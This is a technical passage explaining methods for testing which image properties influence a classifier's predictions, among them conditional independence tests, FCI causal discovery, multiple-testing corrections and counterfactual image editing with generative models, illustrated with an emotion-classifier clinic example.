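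Fixing the label can also create a dependence. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* points out an often unstated exception to Reichenbach's principle: the way data is selected can make two unrelated variables dependent. Suppose annotators label an image positive if it contains a bar, a circle or both, and each shape appears independently in half of the images. Among the positive images, half of those with a bar contain a circle, but all of those without a bar do. A classifier that detects only circles will then give lower scores, on average, to positive images with a bar, and the test will wrongly indicate that bars influence its output.

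The cause is the direction of the arrows between the label and the properties. Reimers and colleagues assume that the label affects the properties, as a disease affects the appearance of the skin, but in the example with bars and circles, the properties determine the label. The same is true in medicine if the "true" diagnosis in a dataset comes from a doctor who looked at the image and applied a rule such as ABCD.

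A positive result therefore means the classifier uses the property or something correlated with it within a class. That can give the clinic reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that asymmetry causes the errors.

### Allowing for causes that nobody recorded

Sani and colleagues use an algorithm to learn a causal graph of the recorded properties and the classifier's prediction, without assuming that the label is the only common cause. They leave the label out of the analysis, and the graph can include common causes that nobody has recorded.

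The algorithm is Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which Spirtes and colleagues introduced in 1995. It starts with a graph in which every variable has an edge to every other. For each pair, it runs conditional independence tests with different sets of the other variables held fixed. If any set makes the two variables independent, FCI removes the edge. It then applies rules to work out the direction of the remaining edges. Users can forbid certain directions in advance, according to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026). Sani and colleagues impose only one such restriction, that the prediction cannot cause any property of the image.

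The result is a partial ancestral graph, which summarises all the causal graphs that would produce the same pattern of independences. Often the data cannot settle the direction of an edge, and FCI then marks the undecided end with a circle. Between a property X and the prediction P, the possibilities are:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → P | The property influences the prediction. |
| X ↔ P | The property does not influence the prediction, but an unrecorded common cause links them. |
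| X ∘→ P | The property influences the prediction, an unrecorded common cause links them, or both. |
| No edge | The two are independent once some set of recorded properties is fixed. |

The simulation with bars, circles and rectangles shows how FCI can detect a cause that is missing from the data. Only vertical bars and circles affected the label, but circles and horizontal bars both made rectangles more likely. With the probabilities that Sani and colleagues chose, about 54% of images with a rectangle contain a circle, compared with 42% of images without one. They generated 5,000 images and trained a network that reached 81% accuracy on a held-out set of 2,000. Then they deliberately left circles out of the list of properties, as if an expert had overlooked them.

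FCI correctly identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction. It placed a two-headed arrow between rectangles and the prediction, which means that rectangles don't influence the prediction and that the two share an unrecorded common cause. An analyst who saw this arrow would know that the list was missing something important.

This inference was possible because of horizontal bars, which make rectangles more likely. If rectangles influenced the prediction, horizontal bars would influence it too. But horizontal bars and the prediction are independent once vertical bars are fixed, so rectangles do not influence the prediction. The prediction cannot cause rectangles either, so the only remaining explanation for their association is an unrecorded common cause.

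Holding the true label fixed would not have solved this problem, because the label in the simulation is partly random. Images with the same label still differ in whether they contain a circle, and rectangles still tend to accompany circles. Given enough images, the test by Reimers and colleagues would flag rectangles.

But FCI could rule out an influence of rectangles only because the data included the horizontal bars. Without them, it would have drawn the undecided edge. To rule out hair colour in the same way, the clinic would need to record something that affects hair colour but neither wrinkles nor the score, such as a family history of early greying. Sani and colleagues accept that the analysis will often be inconclusive. If FCI cannot exclude a common cause anywhere, it returns mostly undecided edges, and the user learns only which properties are irrelevant.

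### What FCI assumes

*Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) describes FCI as sound and complete, meaning that its conclusions are correct and include everything that can be inferred from the pattern of independences. This guarantee depends on several assumptions, including the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything it does not affect once its direct causes are fixed. If this condition fails, an edge may have no causal meaning.

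Another assumption is faithfulness, which requires every independence in the data to reflect a missing connection in the causal graph, so that no influences cancel out. Suppose a classifier gives a high score to faces with glasses or a beard but not to faces with both or neither. If half of the people with glasses and half of those without have beards, half of each group gets a high score. Glasses and the score are then independent, so FCI removes the edge between them, even though putting on or taking off glasses changes every score. *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* reports that real datasets often violate faithfulness. Reimers names similar cases, including effects that cancel out, as a limitation of the label-based test.

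The guarantee also assumes that every independence test is correct, which no finite dataset can ensure. An early mistake can cause others, because FCI uses the edges it has removed to decide the direction of those that remain. Finally, Sani and colleagues require that no recorded property exactly determines another, so the list could not include both the diameter and the area of a circular mole.

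The way the analyst groups values into categories can also change the result. For this reason, *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) runs FCI on two encodings of the same data and merges the graphs. Its graphs were stable across the two encodings, but the method has not yet been tested on artificial data with a known answer.

### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues applied FCI to two real classifiers. For the bird study, they sorted 3,538 photographs into nine broad groups, such as sparrows, and trained a network that classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. The photographs came with 312 yes-or-no attributes, which the researchers merged into 26 properties. For example, four attributes for a solid, spotted, striped or multicoloured back became one property, back pattern.

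They merged the attributes because FCI has to compare images that share the same values of several other properties. Back pattern has five possible values, counting "missing". Holding four such properties fixed would divide the photographs into 625 groups averaging fewer than six images each. For the same reason, the researchers limited FCI to holding at most four properties fixed at a time.

The X-ray study used 239 images, 120 with pneumonia and 119 without. Its network correctly classified about three quarters of the 50 images the researchers had set aside. The properties were seven findings that software had extracted from the radiologists' written reports: an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), effusion, infiltration (a hazy area where something denser than air fills the lung), a mass, a nodule and pneumothorax.

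A single run of FCI can depend heavily on a few images, so Sani and colleagues used bootstrapping. They drew images at random from the original dataset to create new ones, in which some images appeared more than once and others not at all. They ran FCI on 50 such datasets for the birds and 100 for the X-rays. An edge's stability is the share of runs in which FCI found the property to be a cause or possible cause of the prediction.

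For the birds, wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable, followed by tail shape. The researchers were less confident about the other properties, although throat colour may also matter. For the X-rays, atelectasis, infiltration and effusion stood out. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia, whereas a nodule, for example, is probably not. They add that they have no expertise in birds or lungs and that specialists should check the results.

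The X-ray result deserves less confidence than the stability figures suggest. For the images without pneumonia, Sani and colleagues chose X-rays whose reports mentioned no findings. None of these images has any of the seven properties, so every image with effusion is a pneumonia image. The true diagnosis is not a variable in the graph, so it acts as an unrecorded common cause. If the network had learned to recognise some other sign of pneumonia, or a difference in how the two sets of X-rays were taken, its predictions would still vary with effusion. FCI can express this doubt with an undecided edge, but the stability figure counts undecided and definite edges together. Atelectasis, infiltration and effusion could stand out simply because they are the most common findings in the pneumonia images.

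Bootstrapping cannot reveal such an error. Each resampled dataset comes from the same 239 images and has the same flaw, so a false edge can be very stable. Including patients who have effusion but not pneumonia would help much more than more bootstrap runs.

Both studies also gave FCI the predicted label rather than the output score, so FCI could not detect the influence of a property that lowers the score for "sparrow" from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the label. If the vendor provides the scores, the clinic would do better to use them, with an independence test that can handle continuous values.

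The more recent *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) likewise uses FCI cautiously to explain classifiers, treating the resulting graphs as candidate hypotheses rather than confirmed causes. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check their graphs against a known truth. They instead suggest an experiment in which an X-ray is altered to show effusion realistically, changing only what effusion itself would change, to see whether the prediction changes too.

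## Choosing a statistical test and reading its result

The label-based test and FCI both rely on conditional independence tests, which can produce different results on the same data. These tests all share the null hypothesis that the property and the output score are unrelated once another variable, such as the true label, is held fixed. They differ in how they measure any remaining dependence and convert it into a p-value.

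### Partial correlation

The simplest test uses the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. The partial correlation of a property X and a score P, with Z fixed, is

r(X,P | Z) = (r(X,P) − r(X,Z) × r(P,Z)) / √((1 − r(X,Z)²) × (1 − r(P,Z)²))

Another way to get the same number is to fit one straight line predicting X from Z and another predicting P from Z, then correlate their residuals (the prediction errors).

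Suppose the clinic wants to know whether the happy score depends on the width of the mouth. It has 200 photographs, and Z is 1 for happy faces and 0 for all others. The correlation is 0.60 between mouth width and score, 0.70 between mouth width and label, and 0.80 between score and label. The partial correlation is then

(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.80) / √(0.51 × 0.36) ≈ 0.09

so the label accounts for most of the original correlation. To get a p-value, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* gives Fisher's Z test, which multiplies artanh(r) by √(n − k − 3), where n is the number of images and k the number of fixed variables. Here the result is 14 × 0.094 ≈ 1.31. Comparing it with a standard normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.19, which is no evidence of an influence.

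If the variables have a joint normal distribution, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence (Shah and Peters, 2018, *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*). Otherwise the test can miss a real dependence or report a false one. If happy faces score 0.8 when upright and 0.6 when tilted ten degrees to either side, tilt affects the score, but its correlation with the score is zero. If age affects both wrinkles and the score along a curve, a straight line removes only part of its effect, and the rest remains in both sets of residuals, which can then correlate even if wrinkles have no effect on the score. Reimers and colleagues used partial correlation only for their box-and-cross network, where they knew that the relationships were linear.

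### Three tests for curved relationships

Conditional HSIC (short for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) works with similarities between images. A function called a kernel turns the property values a and b of two images into a similarity between 0 and 1:

exp(−(a − b)² / (2σ²))

With σ set to 10 years, the similarity between ages 54 and 55 is 0.995, and the similarity between ages 54 and 84 is 0.01. The test checks whether images with similar property values also tend to have similar scores, beyond what their labels explain, so it can detect the effect of tilt.

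In *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022) set σ to the median distance between pairs of images. For the p-value, they shuffled the property values and the scores among images with the same label, recalculated the result, and repeated this 1,000 times. Shuffling breaks any link between property and score but preserves each one's link with the label. The p-value is small if few of the shuffled datasets give a result as high as the original. A badly chosen σ can hide a relationship, and the method's computing time grows faster than the number of images, so Penzel and colleagues ran it on random samples of 1,000.

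*Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery* (Strobl, Visweswaran and Zhang, 2017) presents the randomized conditional correlation test (RCoT), which is designed for speed. The test transforms the property with five randomly chosen cosine waves, the score with five others, and the fixed variables with 25 more. Linear regression then removes whatever the 25 transformed fixed variables predict about the other ten. The test checks whether the property's residuals and the score's residuals still vary together. This is in effect partial correlation, applied to all 25 pairings of a transformed property with a transformed score. A formula gives an approximate p-value, so the test needs no shuffling. RCoT processed a million data points in just over six seconds, while the exact kernel test it approximates ran out of memory at 5,000.

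The formula is accurate only for large samples. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (Runge, 2017) reports simulations in which RCoT needed about 500 data points with one fixed variable and about 1,000 with eight. Reimers and colleagues used RCoT on 120 sparrow photographs and on object classes with fewer than 75 images, so the resulting p-values are only rough.

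RCoT can also miss influences that cancel out between classes. For example, glasses might make the classifier predict "happy" more often for smiling faces and less often for sad ones, by the same amount. Strobl and colleagues give a numerical example of this kind but consider it contrived, because the effects must cancel exactly. Testing each expression separately avoids the problem.

Runge's own test, CMIknn, counts neighbours to estimate the conditional mutual information. This measures how much the property helps predict the score once the fixed variables are known, and it is zero only if property and score are conditionally independent. For each image, CMIknn finds the distance to the k-th nearest image, measured on property, score and label together. Suppose k is 20, and 200 images lie within this distance in label alone, 40 in label and property, and 50 in label and score. If property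 and score were unrelated given the label, about 40 × 50 / 200 = 10 images would be close in all three. There are actually 20, twice as many, so this image contributes log 2, or about 0.69. The estimate is the average contribution over all images.

To calculate the p-value, CMIknn exchanges property values only between images with similar values of the fixed variables, usually among the five nearest. Shuffling the whole dataset would also break the link between the property and those variables, which would cause false alarms. In Runge's simulations, CMIknn kept false alarms near the intended rate for most samples of 50 to 2,000 data points. It also handled a rapidly oscillating relationship for which RCoT gave a false alarm every time. But the test is slow on large datasets, and Runge designed it for continuous variables. In an example with discrete variables, its false alarm rate was 7%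 to 11% at a threshold of 5%. Class labels are discrete, so a variant such as the one in *A KNN-Based Non-Parametric Conditional Independence Test for Mixed Data* may be a better choice.

### What no test can guarantee

Shah and Peters proved that no conditional independence test can both limit false alarms for all continuous data and detect real dependence better than chance. If a test gives false alarms at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and P are independent given Z, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever form the dependence takes and however many images there are.

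He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the reason in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* with two variables that each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C, the variable being held fixed, plus some noise. Anyone who knows C exactly knows that digit, so the two variables are independent given C. But nobody would think to check the thirtieth digit, so they appear strongly dependent. Any real dependence can be imitated in this way, with some fine detail of C accounting for all of the apparent dependence. A test that does not report dependence in any of these imitations must also miss the real dependence.

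The theorem applies only if the fixed variable is continuous. Shah and Peters point out that if Z takes just a few values, such as seven emotions, one can test for ordinary dependence within each class and combine the results. Shuffling within classes then keeps false alarms at the chosen rate, provided the images are independent. The theorem is therefore not a problem for the clinic if it fixes only the expression, but it becomes one if the clinic also fixes exact age, because few patients are exactly the same age. The clinic then has to make an assumption about the data, for example that scores change smoothly with age, and should state it alongside the result.

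He and colleagues doubt that the theorem explains why these tests so often fail in practice, and blame prediction errors instead. Like partial correlation, many kernel tests predict the property and the score from the fixed variables and then compare the residuals. If both predictions are wrong in similar places, the residuals are related even when the property has no influence. In one simulation with 200 data points for fitting the predictions, the false alarm rate was 21% at a threshold of 5%. Collecting more test data raises this rate unless the predictions also improve, because the test then detects the prediction errors more reliably.

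The same problem occurred with real faces, in a test of whether a region such as the eyes adds information about age that the rest of the image lacks. With a good age predictor, the p-values stayed above 0.05. The same network trained from scratch predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region. A region could therefore seem to matter just because the age predictor was poor.

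Two papers are more optimistic. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues that existing worst-case bounds greatly overstate the false alarms that occur in practice. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) introduces a kernel test that tended to control false alarms much better than earlier methods on several difficult benchmarks, although the test's guarantee still requires accurate predictions.

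### Committees of tests

Penzel and colleagues run conditional HSIC, RCoT and CMIknn and accept the majority verdict at a threshold of 0.01. They cite Shah and Peters' theorem as a reason. But a majority vote is itself a test, so the theorem also applies to it whenever a fixed variable is continuous.

The benefit of majority voting depends on how often the tests make the same mistakes. If each of the three tests gives a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority does so only 0.03% of the time. If all three always give false alarms on the same datasets, the rate stays at 1%. The actual rate is probably in between, because the tests analyse the same images and two of them use the same type of kernel. Majority voting can also make weak influences harder to detect. If each test detects an influence 40% of the time, independently of the others, the majority detects it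 only 35% of the time.

Voting helps when only one test is wrong, but it cannot correct a problem in the data. In the earlier example, three good tests would all flag hair colour even though the classifier responds only to wrinkles.

### When a test finds nothing

A p-value of 0.19 does not show that mouth width has no influence. The 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation, a range of values compatible with the data, runs from −0.05 to 0.23, so the influence could be zero or fairly substantial.

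Statistical power is the chance of detecting an influence that exists. For an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 at a significance threshold of 0.01, Fisher's Z test needs about 1,160 images. Power usually falls as the analyst fixes more variables, so fixing every recorded property as a precaution can hide the influence the clinic is looking for.

### Many properties and classes

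Büchner and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.01 to test 12 properties against seven output scores, or 84 combinations per classifier. If no property had any influence, 84 independent tests at this threshold would produce at least one false alarm 57% of the time. Most of their results were significant, so chance cannot explain the overall pattern, but a few individual results could be false alarms.

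The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. The Holm-Bonferroni method, which Sture Holm published in 1979, gives the same protection and finds more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with the threshold divided by the number of tests, the second with the threshold divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that is too large. Here is an invented example with five properties and a threshold of 0.05:

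| Property | p-value | Compare with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 0.004 | 0.05 / 5 = 0.0100 | Significant |
| Asymmetry | 0.011 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| Age | 0.015 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | Significant |
| Glasses | 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.0250 | Not significant; stop |
| Weight | 0.200 | – | Not significant |

Four properties would count as significant without a correction, but only electrodes would with plain Bonferroni. Holm-Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are related. If the clinic can tolerate a few false alarms among many findings, it can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits their expected share and would also count glasses as significant here.

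Correcting for multiple tests requires very small p-values, which shuffling can produce only with enough shuffles. With 84 tests and a threshold of 0.01, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.00012. A thousand shuffles cannot produce a p-value below about 0.001, so the clinic would need at least 8,400.

### Repeated images and large samples

Büchner and colleagues analysed 8,952 images of only 72 people, an average of 124 images each. The three tests in their committee all assume independent observations, but a hundred photographs of one 54-year-old provide little more information about the influence of age than a few do. A partial correlation of 0.03 would be significant at the 0.01 level with 8,952 independent images, but it would have to be 0.30 with 72. The appropriate threshold for age lies between these two values and depends on how much each person's scores vary from image to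 image.

One solution is to average each person's scores for an expression and analyse people instead of images. Another is to shuffle ages between people, so that all the images of one person receive the same new age. The same person appears with and without electrodes, so the clinic can shuffle the electrode labels within each person's images instead.

Large samples also make trivial influences statistically significant. If the clinic found the same partial correlation of 0.09 in 2,000 independent photographs, the p-value would be about 0.00003, yet mouth width would account for less than 1% of the score variation that the label doesn't explain. With a million images, even a partial correlation of 0.003 would be significant at 0.01.

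### Testing a network while it trains

Penzel and colleagues used their committee to track which properties networks use as they learn. Their first network received lists of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. In half of the lists, the researchers had made either the first or the last number negative, and the network had to recognise these lists. After each epoch, or pass through the 10,000 training examples, they tested each of the 100 numbers as a property.

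Before training, the committee detected an influence from 26 of the numbers. A network with random weights normally responds at least slightly to every input, so the tests had probably missed many weak influences. After 13 epochs, the network matched the 87% accuracy of a simple linear classifier, and the committee detected an influence from three numbers, the two useful ones and one other. The researchers attribute the third to a slightly tilted decision boundary, but it could also be a false alarm, since they tested 98 useless numbers. Accuracy then barely changed for about 20 epochs while the boundary became sharper. By epoch 45, the committee detected an influence from only the two useful numbers.

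The second network learned to distinguish handwritten threes from eights. The 20 properties measured how much each image differed from an average image of each digit and of ten types of clothing. CMIknn reported an influence for nearly all of them throughout training, which the researchers treated as a failure of the test because the other two tests found fewer. By the end of training, more than half of the properties had dropped out of the majority verdict, and the network relied mainly on the differences from three, eight and, unexpectedly, six. The researchers suggest that they may have stopped training too early. It's also possible that, among images of the same digit, the difference from an average six varies with the difference from an average eight, in which case the network might not be using the difference from six at all.

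The third task was to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in a set of over 33,000 images. One network started with random weights and the other with weights from earlier training on everyday photographs. The 12 properties included four based on the ABCD rule, four known sources of bias, such as the patient's age and coloured patches in the picture, and four that should have been irrelevant. After about 200 batches of training images, both networks used roughly 60% of the properties, and by the end of training they used all four sources of bias. Both also used the image's identification number, probably because the numbers are consecutive and so indicate which collection an image came from.

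Both networks relied heavily on colour, but the pre-trained one seemed to rely more on irregular borders, while the other used dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under a skin microscope). A second network with random starting weights gave similar results to the first. Penzel and colleagues suggest that pre-training prevented the network from learning a feature that dermatologists consider useful. The evidence is weak because they report only one pre-trained network, and two of the three tests used samples of just 1,000 images. Also, a significant result for one network and a non-significant result for another don't show that the two differ. Showing a difference would require comparing how strongly the feature influences several networks of each kind.

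## Changing one property of an image

Every test so far compares different photographs, which always differ in more than the property under study. Another approach is to make two versions of the same photograph that differ in one property, run the classifier on both and compare the scores. The person, expression and lighting are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a difference in the scores, even if nobody recorded them. But anything that changed along with the property can explain it, so the test depends on how well the edit isolates that property.

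There are five common ways to make such an image:

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographing again | The same object or person | A real photograph with a new property value | Lighting, pose or expression changes too, and nobody can change some properties, such as age |
| Rendering | A 3D model and settings for camera and light | A computed picture with exactly the chosen value | The classifier may respond differently to computed pictures than to photographs |
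| Pasting | A photograph and a cut-out element | The photograph with the element added | The edges, size or shadows are wrong |
| Removing and filling | A photograph and the outline of an object | The photograph with invented background in place of the object | The filling has artefacts, or the object's shadow remains |
| Generative editing | A photograph and a written instruction | A redrawn photograph | The change does not happen, or other properties change too |

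### Photographs, rendered scenes and pasted elements

In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler tested whether an object's orientation influences CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They put a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable in front of a neutral background, photographed each through a full turn, and compared every photograph with ten descriptions of each animal. CLIP converts an image and a description into two lists of numbers and calculates their cosine similarity, which is higher when the image and description match better. The class with the best-matching descriptions becomes the label.

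Orientation had a statistically significant influence for all three toys. The stegosaurus matched its own descriptions best when it stood sideways to the camera and worst when it faced directly towards or away from it. The descriptions of the other two animals matched best near these low points, but CLIP still chose the right animal at every angle. The elephant and the giraffe instead scored highest shortly after half a turn. One weakness of such a set-up is that the lamps stay still while the toy turns, so the shading changes with the toy's angle.

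Because a turntable cannot turn a toy upside down, the supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* adds a 3D model of a frog, rendered at every degree of rotation around each of three axes. Rendering also removes the random noise of a camera sensor. The images were least similar to its descriptions when the frog was upside down. Büchner and colleagues likewise used a 3D face model to alter the symmetry of faces.

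In the simplest artificial images, an edit can change one property and nothing else. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones in images of a single bar. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The researchers then changed only the colour of each bar. The network made the same predictions as before, so it had learned to ignore colour. TCAV, which defines a concept by example pictures, still gave colour the maximum score of 1.

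Pasting keeps most of a real photograph intact. It can also be gradual if the pasted element is partly transparent. Each pixel then becomes

α × element + (1 − α) × photograph

where α runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). Penzel and Denzler used this method to fade coloured patches into pictures of melanomas. Goyal and colleagues point out that the measured effect depends on the process that produces the images. A car that was really in the street casts a shadow and reflects its surroundings, but the same cut-out car pasted into a hundred streets does not. A classifier may respond to one and not the other.

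Even simple image processing can change more than the intended property. To darken the background of their cat and dog pictures, Penzel and Denzler assumed that the animal was in the middle and darkened pixels more towards the edges. On average, no network's prediction flipped. But for some dogs, the network trained on the original pictures switched to "cat" at the strongest settings. Penzel and Denzler suspect that the darkening had reached the animal itself.

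### Removing objects automatically

OCCAM, which Russo and colleagues published in May 2026, automates the removal of objects. A multimodal language model, Gemma 3, lists the concepts it finds in an image. SAM 3, a segmentation model, outlines the pixels that belong to each concept. An inpainting model called LaMa then deletes these pixels and fills the gap to match the surroundings. OCCAM removes one concept at a time and records how much the classifier's confidence in its original label drops:

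drop = confidence before removal − confidence after removal

All of this requires only the classifier's outputs.

Russo and colleagues tested three classifiers on 15,380 images each. Removing a concept lowered confidence by an average of 47% to 52% of its original value, depending on the classifier. Removing the most influential concept in each image lowered it by 94% to 96%. With CE-FAM, an earlier method that needs access to the network's inner layers, the corresponding drops were 44% to 49% and 84% to 88%. OCCAM found at least one concept it could outline in 99.6% of images, compared with 82.0% for CE-FAM.

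These drops are less informative than they look. One of the concepts is often the object that the label names, such as the macaw in an image labelled "macaw", so removing it would naturally lower the classifier's confidence. The researchers excluded only outlines that covered at least 99% of the image, so some removals may have left very little of the picture. Their percentages also count any rise in confidence as zero, so the average drop would be positive even if removals only moved the confidence up and down at random.

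OCCAM makes the results more useful by combining them across images in a database that users can query. For the macaw class, removing the plumage greatly lowered one classifier's confidence, while removing the beak or the eye had little effect. The classifier may still use beaks, because if several features are each sufficient, removing any one of them changes nothing. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that remains recognisable by its tyres and windscreen after someone removes its headlights.

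Russo and colleagues therefore also removed several concepts together, choosing from the three most influential for each of five image-text models. For one version of CLIP, accuracy fell from 69% to 23% with one concept removed, 11% with two and 7% with three. The accuracy of SigLIP, a similar model, fell from 78% to 14% with three removed, which suggests that it relies on a somewhat wider range of evidence.

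OCCAM's main limitation is that it can test only concepts that have an outline. It discards any concept that SAM 3 cannot locate, which rules out symmetry, blur and camera angle. Some of the remaining concepts cannot really be removed either. For SigLIP, "youth" was among the most important concepts for recognising volleyball. Removing the "youth" pixels presumably deletes a young person, but testing the effect of age would require an image of the same person at another age.

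### Editing with a written instruction

Generative editing can change properties that cannot be cut out of an image. Most generative editors are diffusion models, which are trained to predict random noise added to images. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. An editing model also bases its predictions on the original image and an instruction, such as "change the fur color to black".

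The guidance scale controls how strongly the instruction affects the result. At each step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the instruction and once without. It then exaggerates the difference:

ē(z, c) = e(z, ∅) + s × (e(z, c) − e(z, ∅))

Here z is the unfinished picture in compressed form, c is the instruction, ∅ means no instruction, e is the network's prediction, and s is the guidance scale. Suppose the network predicts 0.30 for one of the numbers in z without the instruction and 0.34 with it. A scale of 0 gives 0.30, the prediction without the instruction, while a scale of 1 gives 0.34 and a scale of 5 gives 0.50.

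Penzel and Denzler raised s in small steps to produce a series of pictures in which the same dog's fur gradually changed from light to black. For one dog, they raised it from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which gives about 90 pictures. Unlike a single pair of pictures, such a series can show where a prediction flips and whether a score rises and then falls. Their editor has another scale that controls how closely the result follows the original picture. Changing it mostly shifted the point at which predictions flipped, so they kept it fixed within each series.

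### Why the guidance scale is not a unit of measurement

The guidance scale multiplies a difference between two noise predictions, and its effect on the finished picture varies. It therefore does not measure the property itself, and a scale of 6 does not mean twice as much black as a scale of 3. With the same instruction and settings, the fur of one dog in the supplement begins to darken at a lower scale than that of another.

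A change in the score between scales 3 and 4 may reflect a large change in fur colour for one dog and none for another. Averaging over many dogs can also hide abrupt changes in the classifier's predictions, because the average score falls smoothly if each dog's prediction flips at a different scale. Comparisons between properties are even harder to interpret, because one step of fur colour and one step of background brightness have no common unit. The background may seem to have little influence only because the editor barely changed it.

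When Penzel and Denzler turned a person's hair grey in an image, they stopped at a scale of 9.75 because higher values produced unwanted artefacts. A drop in the score at the end of a series may therefore be due to such artefacts.

Where possible, it is better to measure the property in each finished picture. For fur colour, an analyst could plot the average brightness of the fur against the classifier's score. The guidance scale then only produces a range of pictures.

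### Side effects

The most serious objection to generative editing is that it rarely changes only one property. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current editors may alter a person's hair and skin when instructed only to add glasses. If the classifier's score then falls, the changes to hair and skin may have caused the drop instead of the glasses.

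Suppose again that an emotion classifier gives happy faces 0.80 without wrinkles and 0.60 with them, and ignores hair colour. The clinic uses an editor to turn the hair grey in 100 photographs of people without wrinkles, but the editor also adds wrinkles to 30 of them. The average score falls to

(70 × 0.80 + 30 × 0.60) / 100 = 0.74

and hair colour appears to have an effect of 0.06. This is the same false conclusion that the clinic might have drawn from unedited photographs, and for the same reason. Grey hair and wrinkles go together in the pictures that the editor learned from, so it tends to produce them together. More photographs would only make the false effect more significant.

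Goyal and colleagues raise this objection to their own method. They trained a generative model on the same images as the classifier, and warn that such a model may add cars to a picture when it should add only bicycles. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a collection of portraits in which most of the older people are men. An editor trained on these portraits may turn a woman into a man when it makes her older.

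It isn't always clear which changes count as side effects. Chen and colleagues want an edit to change only what the instruction names, while Pan and Bareinboim want it to include whatever the change would cause in reality. By their definition, an older face may need greyer hair but should keep its gender. Both definitions are reasonable, and the choice depends on what is being tested. A clinic needs the grey hair to test how the classifier will treat older patients, but grey hair would confound a test of whether wrinkles alone matter.

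Pan and Bareinboim also proved that better training cannot solve the problem entirely. An editor can perfectly learn how images and their labels are distributed and still make the wrong edit, because different causal models can produce the same images but different edits. This remains true even if the editor's designers know the causal graph of the labelled properties. Pan and Bareinboim's own method offers a weaker guarantee, which is that the edit will be consistent for the features the user lists as important, but not necessarily for others.

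The theorem is only a limited problem for testing classifiers, because the clinic just needs two pictures that differ only in the glasses, and it can inspect both. It doesn't need to know exactly how a patient would have looked with glasses. Penzel and Denzler argue similarly and consider human inspection necessary. They add that their editor learned from pairs of pictures before and after a change, whereas the theorem assumes only ordinary images. However, another generative model produced those pairs, so they may contain unintended changes too.

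### How often edits fail

Penzel and Denzler describe two failures from their own study, in which they told an image editor to darken or brighten the background and keep the fur colour unchanged. In one picture, the background hardly changed but the animal did. In another, the background changed correctly but a different animal appeared. They think such edits were rare in the editor's training data, and they switched to darkening the edges by hand.

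Newer editors also make unintended changes. Li and Chu (2026), in *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, gave five editors 200 images and instructions to replace the text inside a marked box. On average, the editors changed between 3.49% and 11.46% of the pixels outside the box. One editor, instructed to rename a noodle shop on its sign, also changed the shop's name on a distant menu.

Li and Chu classified about 40% to 58% of the changed regions as related in meaning to the edit, whatever their distance from the box, and take this as evidence that the editors understand the scene. That conclusion is doubtful because they set the threshold for "related" near the median similarity, so roughly half of the regions would count as related anyway. But the menu example still shows that side effects can be related in meaning to the edit. Such side effects are worse for testing classifiers than random damage,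 because they are the most likely to resemble the effect of the property.

Training can reduce unintended changes to the rest of the image, but so far only slightly. Chen and colleagues trained an image-editing model with rewards for following the instruction and for leaving everything else unchanged. On 600 test images, this reduced the change outside the target area by 8.4%. In one example, the trained model added a cake to a table but replaced the dish that was already there.

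These figures come from everyday scenes and pictures of text, so the clinic has to measure for itself how often an editor would fail on its portraits.

### Checking the edits

The simplest way to check an edited image is to look at it. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), five annotators reviewed pairs of portraits in which an editor had changed the person's apparent sex. They judged whether the change was correct and whether other features, such as blond or grey hair, had stayed the same. People easily notice a replaced animal but are much less likely to notice slightly smoother skin, and a classifier may respond to changes that no person can see.

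Software can check whether the changes are in the right place. Ding and colleagues outlined the target object, aligned the original and edited images, and counted the changed pixels. They accepted an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and less than 30% of those outside it did. They retried each failed edit once, which fixed about 20% of the failures, and excluded the rest. The check still allows almost a third of the background to change, and it misses unwanted changes inside the outline. In an example from *DLEBench* (2026), a test of edits to small objects, an editor turns a T-shirt into a hoodie when told only to change its colour. An outline is also not useful for a property such as age, which affects the whole face.

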